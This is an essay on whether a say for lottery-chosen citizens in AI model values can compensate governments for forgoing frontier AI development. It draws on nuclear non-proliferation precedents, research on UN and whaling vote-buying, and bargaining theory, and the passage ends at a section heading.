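# Why citizen participation may be worthless to governments as compensation for AI restraint

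## The proposed exchange: AI restraint in return for a say in AI values

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do this work, most of them in the United States and China. Researchers who think it could end in catastrophe have proposed agreements under which states would hold back from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, contains draft treaty text for governments that want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. States usually want compensation for what they give up. A restraint deal is an agreement in which a state forgoes frontier AI and gets something in return. The other side could offer, for example, a say in the values that advanced AI systems follow.

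A hypothetical country of forty million people has good universities, a few large data centres and a start-up that could, with public money, train a model not far behind the best. The leading AI states ask its government to stop the project and promise not to start another. In return, they offer cheap access to their own models and forty places for the country's citizens in an international body that advises on the values those models should follow. A lottery selects the forty citizens, who hear experts, debate for a few weekends and vote as they see fit. The finance ministry can roughly estimate what the cheap access is worth, but it is much less clear how it should value the forty places.

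Citizen participation is arguably worth close to nothing to a government as compensation for AI restraint. A government bargains with things it can grant, refuse or trade, and it cannot do any of these with the votes of forty citizens who do not take its orders. Even if those citizens improved the models a good deal, their government might still have no reason to give up anything in return for their participation.

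### The nuclear bargain

Most restraint proposals borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), distinguishes states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from all other states. The other states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that they keep this promise (Article III).

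Most of what non-nuclear-weapon states get in return for forgoing nuclear weapons is in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All parties keep the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for those purposes. States that can help others must do so, with particular regard for developing regions. The right holds only "in conformity with Articles I and II", and New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* treats the benefits as likewise conditional on a state's keeping its non-proliferation promises. Both sides keep some leverage, since suppliers can stop supplying a state that cheats, and Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

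The treaty also gives its member states a voice. Any party may propose an amendment, which passes if a majority of all parties approve it, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. A Board seat thus carries a veto over changes to the treaty, and only states hold seats, not members of the public. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the Board has 35 members, each representing a different nation. Countries with advanced nuclear technology are guaranteed 13 of the places, and the agency's General Conference elects members to the other 22 for two years.

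AI proposals copy this design fairly openly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that an international agency monitor how each state regulates frontier AI, and that only compliant states be allowed to import the most advanced AI chips. This differs from Article IV in that a state would qualify for chips by regulating its developers, without having to renounce development. But a state that did renounce development would still want chips, because running AI systems for a whole economy takes a lot of them.

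*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals researchers had published since 2023 and identified three inducements for states to sign: a joint research laboratory, a share of AI resources and technology, and restrictions by certified states on trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Older agreements made similar offers. The IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and the chemical weapons agency helps its members with peaceful chemistry. Wasil and colleagues count this help among the reasons states take part.

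The analogy is imperfect because a reactor and a bomb are different machines, so a nuclear power can supply one and withhold the other, while a frontier model is a single product with both civilian and military uses. Its owner can let foreigners use it through an online interface while keeping the model itself, and can close that interface overnight. An AI version of Article IV would therefore probably leave the recipient more dependent on the supplier than a country with a finished reactor on its own soil. A government that sees this will ask for some leverage over the supplier, and a say in how the models behave at first appears to provide it.

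### What a forgoing state could receive

The usual name for the payment side of such a deal is benefit sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define it as efforts to support and speed up international access to the economic or wider social benefits of AI. They sort it by what changes hands:

- resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, training methods and skilled people
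- access to finished systems, through applications, interfaces or openly released models
- money, for instance a portion of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue

People want benefit sharing for different reasons, which favour different items on that list. Some want growth in poorer countries, which money or cheap access can support. Others want countries to be able to steer their own technological future, which Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination, because most nations may come to rely on foreign AI systems while having little influence over their development. The motive closest to a restraint deal is geopolitical. A leading state shares benefits to win partners, to get others to accept safety rules, or, according to Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, to make losing an AI race seem less damaging.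 A country that expects to share in the gains whoever wins has less reason to race.

A say in AI values is not on the list. It is not a resource, it does not give access to anything, and nobody can spend it. The closest thing in the report by Dennis and colleagues is a final recommendation that low- and middle-income countries be represented where AI governance decisions are made. They present this representation, which is for countries rather than citizens, as a condition for good decisions about benefits, not as payment.

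A say in AI values might still meet a real demand. Clare and colleagues point out that a share of the financial proceeds gives the recipient the most flexibility but may do nothing for its concerns about self-determination and participation in AI development. If a government objects to foreigners deciding how the software in its schools and hospitals behaves, money does not resolve that objection.

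An earlier proposal went further and offered influence as one reason to join. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) described an international facility that would be the only developer of advanced AI, while its member states enforced a moratorium on everyone else. It described inclusive membership as "a core incentive for states" because those that would otherwise be left out of a technology race could influence the direction of AI development and share in what the facility produced.

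This is the clearest precedent for offering influence in exchange for restraint, but it is weaker than it looks. Hausenloy and colleagues assert without testing that states would find influence attractive, and they set aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible. They also expect that security concerns may force a compromise in which many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced research, which would reduce the influence meant to persuade the others to join. Most importantly for the forty places, the consortium's members are states. Even if governments would give up a lot for influence of their own, they might not do so for influence held by their citizens.

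### Who writes an AI system's values

Citizens could be given a say in AI values most obviously through the model specification, the document in which an AI company states how its AI should behave and which values it should follow. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document contains hard rules that neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override, and defaults that they can. It also contains a "chain of command", which determines whose instruction takes priority when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and tests whether they do.

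OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, reorganising its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Much of the wording changed, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally the same, with the Spec still the only source of instructions at the highest level. A say in that level might be worth having, because anyone who could edit it would set rules that nobody further down could undo.

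At present, only OpenAI employees can edit the Model Spec. Any employee may comment or propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports the company's account of the division of labour: OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, while developers and users direct the models within them. The public can send in its views, but OpenAI decides what to do with them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the company has asked people where they disagree with the new balance, and OpenAI credits public feedback with many earlier changes.

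The same holds at Anthropic, which publishes a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude. Abiri (2026), a law professor, points out in the critique *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the document ranks Anthropic first among those Claude should heed. Abiri also describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The resulting constitution overlapped by roughly half with the company's own. A model that the researchers trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well at language and reasoning tasks. Ordinary people's principles thus changed how a model behaved, but the company was free to ignore them, and by Abiri's account its constitution of January 2026 neither mentions the experiment nor adopts any of its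 lessons.

So a government that promises foreigners a say in a model specification is promising something it does not own. To keep the promise, it has to bind a company by passing a law, attaching a condition to a licence or contract, or getting the company itself to sign the deal. It probably has to bind several companies, since each developer keeps its own document (Microsoft published one in September 2026, as Constantin mentions). Even then, the promise may not cover the systems that most worry a foreign government. Anthropic has said that it would not necessarily train the models it supplies to the US military on the same constitution. In February 2026, the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude and Anthropic refused. Abiri observes that the limits in dispute were in a contract and that the constitution played no part.

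OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A recommendation has to get into the text, then into the training, then into the model's behavior, and it can get lost at each step. All this lowers the worth of any say in AI values, but it affects a diplomat's vote as much as a citizen's, so it cannot explain why a citizen's vote would be worth less than a diplomat's.

### Who instructs the person who speaks

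If the government instead filled the forty places with delegates it appointed, told how to vote and could replace at short notice, the body would have the same powers, the same agenda and the same number of people from that country. Only the source of the delegates' instructions would be different.

These delegates hold state seats, as IAEA governors do. A state seat is a place in a decision-making body for someone whom a government chooses and instructs. The forty people from the lottery are an example of citizen participation, which means any say that ordinary people have without their government's instructions, whether they are chosen by lottery, elected or consulted. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to resemble a population, which learns about a question, deliberates and reports.

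Whether a government can instruct a member is a better dividing line than nationality, expertise or method of selection. Both sets of forty hold the same passports, and a ministry can send a philosopher just as a lottery can pick an engineer. A member whom voters elect to a global assembly is on the citizens' side if no minister can direct or recall them, while a prominent academic is on the government's side if the foreign ministry can recall them for a wrong vote.

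### What a government would count

A government deciding on a restraint deal can be pictured as doing a sum. It signs when

$$S + T + V \geq C$$

Each term is a difference from the outside option, meaning what the government gets if there is no agreement.

$S$ is the extra safety a state gains from its own signature. If the other states would restrain AI anyway, a mid-sized country gets most of the protection without joining, so $S$ is small. A treaty's drafters can raise $S$ by having the treaty take effect only once enough states have joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, entered into force only after its three depositary governments and forty other states had ratified it.

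$T$ is the access, money and security a government receives, including all forms of benefit sharing and any promise of protection. A careful government discounts $T$ for the chance that the supplier will later withdraw these benefits or threaten to. Dennis and colleagues list this kind of coercion among the main problems with benefit sharing.

$C$ is what the state gives up, including an industry, a military option and the freedom to change its mind. It depends heavily on what the state could otherwise have built. Belfield expects that, if costs keep rising, only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training. $C$ is low for a country that is priced out, so almost any offer will do. It is high for countries with a real prospect of a frontier programme, and their restraint is worth the most to everyone else. $C$ also depends on the terms of the deal. *Living constitutions*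 (2026) proposes that societies write and keep revising constitutions for their own sovereign models, so that they aren't left with the values that frontier companies choose. A state could still do this under a deal that lets it keep a smaller national model. Forbidding such a model would raise $C$ and make the state more dependent on whatever say it gets in other people's models.

$V$ is the value to the government of the say on offer, and it is the term in dispute.

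Suppose the cabinet in the invented case estimates, in made-up figures of billions of dollars a year, that $S = 3$, $T = 5$ and $C = 10$. The offer is 2 short. If the cabinet values forty instructed delegates at 2, it signs. If it values forty independent citizens at nothing, the leading states have to make up the difference by raising $T$ to 7 or asking for less restraint. If the leading states count the citizens' places as payment and the cabinet does not, they will believe their offer is fair and not understand why it was refused.

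It is easy to slide from one complaint about the citizens' places to a much bigger one, so three claims need to stay apart.

**Citizen participation gives a government no leverage.** A party has leverage when it can change another's behaviour by making the other's gains or losses depend on what it chooses. A government that cannot decide how the forty people vote cannot offer their votes or threaten to withhold them.

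**Citizen participation has no value to a government.** This claim sets $V = 0$ in the sum. It depends on the further premise that governments value a say only for the leverage it brings, which is open to challenge. A government might care whether its people see the arrangement as legitimate, meaning that they believe the institution has the right to decide. It might also want credit at home for winning them a voice, or welcome the effect of an open forum on a rival that controls its own public's information. Whether any of this amounts to much is contested. Showing that $V$ is above zero would not be enough, because it has to reach 2 in the example.

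The argument does not require citizen participation to have no value at all, and the 2023 experiment is evidence that it has some. The forty citizens may value their places highly, and their work may improve the models. But the sum includes these gains only if the government that signs cares about them.

No author appears to have stated the whole argument. Its parts come from bargaining theory, the study of how parties that could each walk away divide the gains from agreeing. In that theory, a party can win concessions through its outside option (what it would get without a deal), threats it would actually carry out, and issue linkage, which makes a concession on one question depend on a concession on another. The remaining question is which of these tools a government can use through a vote it controls, and which it would still have without that control.

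## How a government turns a seat into leverage

Suppose the forty places are state seats, and the international body is about to vote on how AI models should describe a disputed border between two other countries. One of those countries cares a lot about the wording. The government with the forty delegates doesn't, but it wants to fish in that country's waters. Its foreign minister offers the forty votes in exchange for a fishing agreement, and the other country accepts.

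Five things make this deal possible:

1. The government controls the vote.
2. Another state wants the vote enough to give something up for it.
3. The government can promise the vote on a condition, so that the other state gets it only by paying.
4. The other state can see whether the delegates voted as promised.
5. The government can withhold its vote next time if the payment stops.

Control comes first because the other four depend on it. A government may only partly control even its own national delegation. At the International Labour Organization, for example, workers' and employers' delegates vote separately from their governments.

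Making the promise conditional is easier between states than within one. A politician who pays citizens for their votes usually commits a crime, but *International Vote Buying* (2013) describes the same conduct between states as legal and fairly routine. Still, no court is likely to enforce such a bargain, so each side has to rely on the other wanting to deal again.

*Vote-Trading in International Institutions* (Eldar 2008) distinguishes two ways a state can influence another state's vote. In vote-buying, it offers a benefit or makes a threat that depends on how the other state votes. In logrolling, it offers its own vote on another question, in the same institution or a different one. The fishing agreement is vote-buying. If the other country had instead promised to support the government's candidate for an international court, that would have been logrolling.

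The best-documented case in Eldar's account is the UN Security Council's 1990 vote to authorise force against Iraq, which had occupied Kuwait. To win wide support, the United States promised financial aid to Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia and Zaire, and offered China an end to trade sanctions and support for a $114.3 million World Bank loan. Yemen opposed the resolution and lost $70 million a year in American aid.

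### What Security Council seats have brought in

The Security Council allows a better test of whether governments usually benefit from holding a seat than a few well-known deals do. Besides the five permanent members, which hold vetoes, ten countries serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately, so researchers can compare the same country on and off the Council.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid developing countries received while serving on the Council with the aid they received at other times, using American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001. It allows for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes in aid from year to year, and regional trends. A country's American aid was 59% higher while it served, and its UN aid was 8% higher. For a typical country, that meant about $16 million more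 a year from the United States and $1 million more from the UN.

The UN average is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the American one is significant only by a lenient standard. The differences between years are more convincing. Kuziemko and Werker counted the *New York Times* articles each year that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council, and sorted the years into three groups by that count. In the years with the fewest articles, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the years with the most, their American aid rose by nearly 170% (roughly $45 million) and their UN aid by about 53% (roughly $8 million).

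This pattern helps to rule out the explanation that a country becoming better connected might win both a Council seat and more aid without trading anything. Governments start campaigning for seats years ahead, and they can't know whether a war will break out during their term. Whether a country serves in a busy year is therefore mostly luck, yet the countries that did serve in busy years received the extra aid.

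The timing of American aid also fits this explanation. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the Council, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of service and then fell back to roughly its old level. If membership had simply made donors more aware of a poor country's needs, some of the increase would probably have lasted.

Within the UN, the clearest increase came from the children's agency, UNICEF, whose aid to members rose by 63% in important years. Every head of the agency since 1947 had been American, so Kuziemko and Werker suspect that the United States was paying members through an agency it could influence, as well as from its own budget.

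Other lenders show a similar pattern. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development aid and international politics*, studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that elected Council members received more World Bank projects, though their loans were no larger. *Global Horse Trading* (2008), by the same researchers, found that Council members were more likely to be in a programme of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. It also found some evidence that the IMF attached fewer conditions to their loans. A finance minister may value fewer conditions more than a slightly larger loan.

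All of these results concern membership, so donors may be buying votes or may only be courting a country that is prominent for two years. It is hard to tell which from the Council's voting record, because most resolutions pass unanimously. Kuziemko and Werker point out that sponsors usually know the count before they call a vote, and drop a resolution that would fail. Nobody can observe how a member would have voted without the money.

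*Buying Votes and International Organizations*, by Dreher, Lang and colleagues, matched aid to Council votes from 1946 to 2015. American allies received more direct aid when they voted with the United States, but less friendly countries did not. *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies*, a summary of the research for general readers, suggests this is because American voters may object if they learn that their taxes went to a hostile government. Washington may instead reward such countries through the World Bank and the IMF, where its role is harder to see.

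### Votes on whaling

The International Whaling Commission is a small organisation well suited to studying vote-buying. It deals with one subject and votes at one meeting a year. Each member has one vote, no member has a veto, and the votes are public. Since 1982 Japan has been on one side, and the United States, Britain and France on the other. Many members have no whaling industry, and two that joined Japan's side, Mongolia and Mali, have no coast.

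Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, used the votes from 1991 to 2006 to examine how aid to a country changed when that country joined the pro-whaling side. The comparison is stronger because there were donors in both camps. If a country were just becoming more prominent, all four donors should have given it more, but if they were paying for votes, Japan's aid should have moved in the opposite direction from the others'.

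Japan's aid to a country rose by about $9 per inhabitant in the year after that country joined its side. After two years the increase was about $18, and it stayed at that level. Across all recipients, Japan's aid averaged only about $7 per inhabitant. Aid did not rise before the switch, which suggests that Japan paid after the vote. Small Caribbean islands account for much of the effect, so the sums were modest. For an island of 70,000 people, $18 each comes to about $1.3 million a year.

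The evidence that the three anti-whaling donors punished these countries is weaker. Their aid did fall after a country joined Japan's side, but it had started falling three or four years earlier. A government that was already losing British or American aid may have looked for another donor. After allowing for the earlier decline, Dippel could not distinguish the later cuts from a continuation of it, although he did find some punishment when he compared only countries already in the Commission.

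Japan also proposed a secret ballot at every meeting from 2001 to 2006, even though secrecy would have made it harder to check any votes it was buying. Dippel suggests Japan may have done this because secrecy would also have protected friendly governments from their own publics, who mostly did not support whaling. Those governments might then have accepted less in exchange for their votes.

Eldar describes frequent vote trading in elections for Security Council seats and International Court of Justice judges, even though those ballots are also secret. Visible delivery therefore seems to be the least strict of the five conditions. Two foreign ministries that will need each other's support again next year may trust each other enough to trade without seeing the ballots. But a ministry still needs control over its delegate, because it cannot reliably promise a vote if it cannot instruct the person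 casting it.

### Payment in other concessions

A country rich enough to have a serious AI project would probably want a concession on another issue rather than development aid. Trading support across issues in this way is called issue linkage, and Eldar gives an example from 1994. The United States wanted the Security Council to approve an intervention in Haiti, which Russia opposed. Russia wanted formal UN recognition for its peacekeepers in Georgia. There are strong indications that Washington promised to support the Georgia resolution, and Russia dropped its opposition to the one on Haiti.

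Linkage can also change what a government is able to accept at home. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. Farmers in both places had kept out foreign competition for decades. Japan and the European Union were more likely to open their farm markets when a formal negotiation tied agriculture to industrial goods.

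*Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001), an earlier version of the research, covers 267 cases of particular commodities and explains how linking farm trade to other issues changes who lobbies. When governments negotiate farm trade on its own, farmers have a strong reason to lobby and almost nobody lobbies against them. If a car maker learns that its export deal will fail unless the farmers give way, it starts lobbying too. A politician can then point to gains as well as losses.

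This works only if people believe the link will hold. In the Tokyo Round of world trade talks, which ended in 1979, governments could pick and choose among ten separate agreements, so a country could refuse farm reform and still get much of the rest. In the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994, governments negotiated everything as a single package. In 1990, Latin American delegations walked out of a meeting in Brussels and refused to negotiate anything until the United States, Japan and the European Community accepted serious farm reform. The next year, the head of the trade organisation put all the parts into one draft text. Japan eventually ended its ban on rice imports, and the Europeans agreed to cut domestic farm subsidies by 20%.

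The same would apply to a say in AI values. State seats would be worth more if the values body's decisions were part of a package that also covered chip supplies and the terms of access to foreign models. A government could then withhold approval of a new model specification until the supplier improved those terms. If the body meets separately and its decisions affect nothing else, the government has to link the issues itself, through private deals that others may not take seriously. In either case, it must be able to order its delegation to hold out, as the Latin American governments did.

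### How a threat changes the split

Bargaining theory gives a rough way to measure leverage. Suppose two states, A and B, can produce a gain worth 100 by agreeing, and have to decide how to divide it. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be their outside options. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the division that makes the product of their gains over those outside options as large as possible. Each side ends up with its outside option plus half of whatever is left:

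$$x_A = d_A + \frac{100 - d_A - d_B}{2}$$

If each side's outside option is 20, then 60 of the total 100 is left over. Each side gets its 20 plus half of the 60, which makes 50.

Suppose A holds a seat, and B needs A's vote for something it wants even if the present talks fail. By threatening to withhold the vote, A can lower B's outside option from 20 to 0. That leaves 80 to split equally, so A gets 60 (its outside option of 20 plus 40) and B gets 40. A gains 10 without carrying out the threat, because B gives way to avoid it.

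Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see what matters:

$$x_A = 50 + \frac{d_A - d_B}{2}$$

The split depends only on the difference between the outside options. A gains half of what B would lose if A carried out its threat, minus half of what A would lose. If A would also lose 20 by withholding its vote, because B would retaliate, both outside options fall to 0 and the split returns to 50–50. Yemen was in a worse position, because the United States could pass the resolution without its vote and still cut its aid. A seat can therefore attract threats as well as payments.

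The formula also shows why close votes matter. If A's vote has only a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome, withholding it lowers B's outside option by 2 on average, from 20 to 18, and raises A's share from 50 to 51. The seat is then worth 1 to A, compared with 10 when its vote is certain to be decisive.

The model assumes that both sides know each other's outside options and believe each other's threats, but governments often bluff. It also has only two parties, while most international bodies have dozens of members whose votes can replace one another.

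### When a seat is worth little

A vote can lose most of its value when many governments are selling. According to Eldar, each vote a buyer collects makes the buyer more likely to win without the remaining members, so those members become willing to accept less. At the world trade talks in Doha in 2001, fourteen developing countries tried to hold out together, but richer states approached them separately with offers and threats. Tanzania reportedly got $3 billion in debt relief, while Mauritius got a non-binding promise of a study programme. The group broke up without achieving its aims.

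The World Trade Organization decides by consensus, so any one of the fourteen could formally have blocked an agreement, but a small country that blocks everyone else comes under heavy pressure to stop. Two years later, at Cancún, a larger group led by Brazil, China and India did stay united, and the meeting ended without a deal. A mid-sized country with forty seats in an AI body might similarly need allies before its votes had much influence.

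Formal voting power is also often tiny. Kuziemko and Werker cite an index by Barry O'Neill, based on how often each Security Council member would cast the deciding vote, that gives each permanent member 19.6% of the power and each elected member less than 0.2%. Elected members received extra aid anyway, so the index probably leaves out something that buyers want, perhaps the appearance of broad support. Japan, too, kept paying for whaling votes although its side never came near the two-thirds majority needed to end the ban on commercial whaling. A simple majority was enough for lesser matters, and in 2006 it passed a pro-whaling declaration that had no effect on the ban.

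Governments sometimes refuse to trade their votes. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States offered aid and better trade terms to Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan, and hinted at punishment, to win their support for a UN Security Council resolution authorizing the war. None of them agreed, and the resolution never reached a vote. Eldar thinks public opposition to the war made it easier for these governments to refuse, and press reports of the inducements made a deal more embarrassing. Votes could be just as hard to buy in a body that is supposed to choose AI values on behalf of everyone, because a government caught selling its vote on how chatbots talk to children would find that hard to justify.

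The biggest doubt about the forty places is that their body only advises. If a developer can ignore a recommendation, losing the vote does the developer's home state very little harm, and another government gains little by threatening to vote against it. Advisory votes can still have value. Eldar reports statistical evidence that aid and loans buy votes even on non-binding resolutions in the UN General Assembly, though Kuziemko and Werker describe the earlier research on Assembly votes as mixed and weak on cause and effect. A leading AI state might similarly pay for an endorsement that helped its companies sell models abroad, though probably much less than for a vote that could change the models.

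Even a seat on a body with real power brings in little money compared with the $2 billion a year that the restraint deal lacked in the invented case. In an important year, a Security Council member received about $45 million in extra American aid, in 1996 dollars. Doubling that for inflation still gives less than a twentieth of the shortfall.

Aid is a poor measure of a seat's full value because it leaves out trade concessions, votes other countries give in return, and influence over the decisions themselves. That influence may be the main attraction for a country that runs its schools and hospitals on foreign AI models. A seat might be worth billions if the body could bind developers and had close votes on rules the leading states cared about. If the body is only advisory and rarely has close votes, a finance ministry would be wise to assign the seat a low value and ask for more chips.

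## Why the same steps fail when citizens hold the voice

In the fishing deal, a government traded forty votes on how a border is described for access to another country's waters. Suppose citizens chosen by lottery now fill the forty places. The other country still cares about the border and may want the votes just as much, but the foreign minister can no longer deliver them.

### Promising the votes

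In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) explains why it is valuable to be able to make a promise. Companies' legal right to be sued helps them borrow, because nobody would lend to a company that no court could hold to its debts. Schelling writes that "the right to be sued is the power to accept a commitment". A bargain needs a promise whenever one party's final action is outside the other's control. In the fishing deal, that action is the vote. The other country relies on the government to keep its word if delegates take orders, but on forty strangers who have promised nothing if the members are chosen by lottery.

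The minister could promise to try to persuade them. Schelling mentions a similar case, in which a government agrees to recommend a measure to its parliament and nobody can tell how hard it tried. One remedy is to make the reward depend on a visible result, as when a corrupt candidate pays voters only after winning. The other country could likewise open its waters only if the assembly approves its wording. But the vote also depends on hundreds of other members, so the government could persuade all forty and still be refused access, or gain access without persuading any of them.

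The other country could also bypass the ministry by announcing that it will open its waters if the forty members vote its way. They might agree out of loyalty to their own fishing towns, and their government would then benefit from votes it does not control. However, an offer to forty private people is hard to keep secret, and before the Iraq war, publicity made it harder for governments to accept American inducements. The members would also have to set aside the question they came to decide. This might work now and then, but a ministry can't offer those votes to anyone in advance.

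### Threatening to withhold them

Many threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt the party that makes them. A union that calls a long strike over a few cents loses wages too, so once the threat has failed, it has little reason to strike. According to Schelling, the party has to bind itself beforehand, for example by staking its reputation on following through or by handing the decision to an agent who gains from carrying out the threat. It should also leave itself as little discretion as possible, since the other side will notice any way out.

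All of these methods are meant to show that a party is willing to carry out its threat, and they assume that it can. A government with state seats may struggle to convince others that it would vote down a model specification it half likes. A government whose citizens hold the places has a more basic problem, because it cannot order them to vote "no". In the earlier bargaining example, the other side's outside option would therefore stay at 20 and the split at 50–50.

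Schelling also suggests making threats in instalments. A donor that cuts aid a little after each misuse of funds is easier to believe than one that threatens to end all aid at once, and the first few cuts show that it is serious. A government with delegates could do the same by opposing a few minor resolutions before an important one. If members chosen by lottery oppose those resolutions, they reveal their own opinions but not their government's resolve.

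Besides keeping its citizens away from the assembly, the government can only threaten to leave the restraint deal and restart its AI project. This threat could be powerful, but only because of the country's engineers and data centres. It would be just as strong if the country had no places in the assembly, so it should not count as a benefit of citizen participation.

A government that cannot direct its citizens' votes is a little safer from coercion. Schelling notes that a secret ballot similarly protects voters who fear coercion, though it is a nuisance to those who would like to sell their votes. Other governments could learn from Yemen's loss of American aid to vote differently, but they could learn much less if a country lost aid over votes its government did not control. A weak state might value this protection, though it would be just as safe if its citizens had no places at all.

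### Trading them for concessions elsewhere

Schelling gives a small example of how issue linkage creates a gain. Two projects each cost 3 and are worth 2 to party A and 4 to party B. The parties can't split the work on a project or pay each other. A would lose by doing either project, so B does both. B spends 6 and gets 8, a net gain of 2, while A spends nothing and gets 4.

Now suppose B offers to do one project if A does the other, and threatens to do neither if A refuses. A can either get nothing or spend 3 to get 4, so A accepts. B's net gain rises from 2 to 5, and A's falls from 4 to 1.

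This works because B really could leave its project undone. A government with delegates could likewise withhold its approval of a model specification until chips arrive. A government without delegates has no approval of its own to withhold, because its citizens will approve or reject the specification whether or not the chips arrive.

The citizens can't link issues for their government either. In another of Schelling's examples, negotiators whose instructions cover only tariffs on cheese and cars are hard to pressure by threatening a tariff on something else. Members of a citizens' assembly are similarly limited to the question the organisers set, and they have no authority to accept chips or fishing rights on their country's behalf. This narrow agenda helps to shield them from pressure, but it also prevents them from winning anything for their government on other issues.

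### Six votes in a thousand

A country's citizens can hold about as large a share of the votes in a world assembly as their government holds in a body of states, so a lack of votes does not seem to explain why the steps fail. Suppose that a world assembly has 1,000 members and gives each country places in proportion to its population. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a country of 50 million gets about six places, or 0.6% of the votes. In a body with one vote for each of 193 states, its government gets one vote, or about 0.5%.

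A standard way to measure voting power is to ask how often a vote would decide the result if everyone else voted at random, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. A motion in the assembly needs 501 votes. Six members who vote together decide the result if between 495 and 500 of the other 994 vote "yes", because the motion then passes with the six and fails without them. Each of those six totals has a probability of about 2.5%, so the chance that the six are decisive is

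$$P \approx 6\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 994}} \approx 0.15$$

One state among 193 is decisive only if the other 192 split exactly 96 to 96:

$$P \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 192}} \approx 0.06$$

The six citizens therefore decide about 15% of votes, and the single state about 6%. In the earlier bargaining example, a vote certain to be decisive was worth 10 to its holder. A 15% chance would be worth 1.5 and a 6% chance 0.6, so by this calculation the country does better in the citizens' assembly.

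The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that votes are close. If each of the other members has a 55% chance of voting "yes", the six decide the result only about 0.1% of the time and the single state about 2% of the time. Near-ties become much rarer in a large body when opinion leans even slightly to one side.

Either way, the government cannot use the six votes, because it controls none of them. The 15% figure requires all six members to vote together, and nobody is there to make them do so. If they vote independently and are equally likely to go either way, they split three against three in nearly a third of votes, and all six agree in only about 3%. Each member has about a 2.5% chance of deciding a vote, but that power belongs to the member. Increasing the number of these votes to sixty would not help the government, because it would not control those either.

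Persuasion does not help much. If the ministry's arguments raise each member's chance of voting "yes" from 50% to 60%, the motion's chance of passing rises by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 15 points if the ministry could switch the whole bloc from "no" to "yes". A foreign state that paid the government whenever the motion passed would mostly be paying for results the government did not cause.

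### A benefit that does not depend on signing

Even a government that valued the assembly highly might have no reason to sign a restraint deal for it. If the lottery covers the whole world, the country of 50 million gets its six places whether or not its government signs.

The government's sum counts only gains over its outside option, so if $v$ is what it thinks the six places are worth, then

$$V = v - v = 0$$

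A world lottery would not reward restraint, because citizens would get seats whatever their governments did. This problem is separate from governments' lack of control, since state seats that every government received automatically would not reward restraint either. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, can refuse to help a state that breaks its non-proliferation promises.

The organisers could give the country something to lose by reserving places for citizens of states that have signed. If those states had half the world's people, the country would get about twelve places by signing and none by staying out. But if the government later left the deal, the loss would fall mainly on its citizens. The ministers who decided to leave would lose nothing they controlled. A cut in chip supplies, by contrast, would affect companies, hospitals and the army, which would all complain to the government.

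Reserved places also shut out people whose governments refuse to sign, including people who could never vote those governments out. And the organisers can limit who takes part more easily than who benefits. If the assembly improves a model specification, everyone who uses the model benefits, including people in countries that kept their AI projects. A developer could refuse to serve those countries, but then the reward for restraint would be access to the model, which the government already counts under $T$.

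It is also hard to tell whether a state that exercises restraint has received anything in return. Schelling describes how, in 1950, the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid to Europe said it would give larger allotments to countries with especially sound policies. The agency had not yet settled the basic allotments, so nobody could have checked whether a country had received its bonus, which made the plan hard to believe. Giving citizens a say in AI values has the same problem. Nobody knows what a specification would have contained without them, so a government cannot easily tell how much their participation changed.

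### If the citizens want what the government wants

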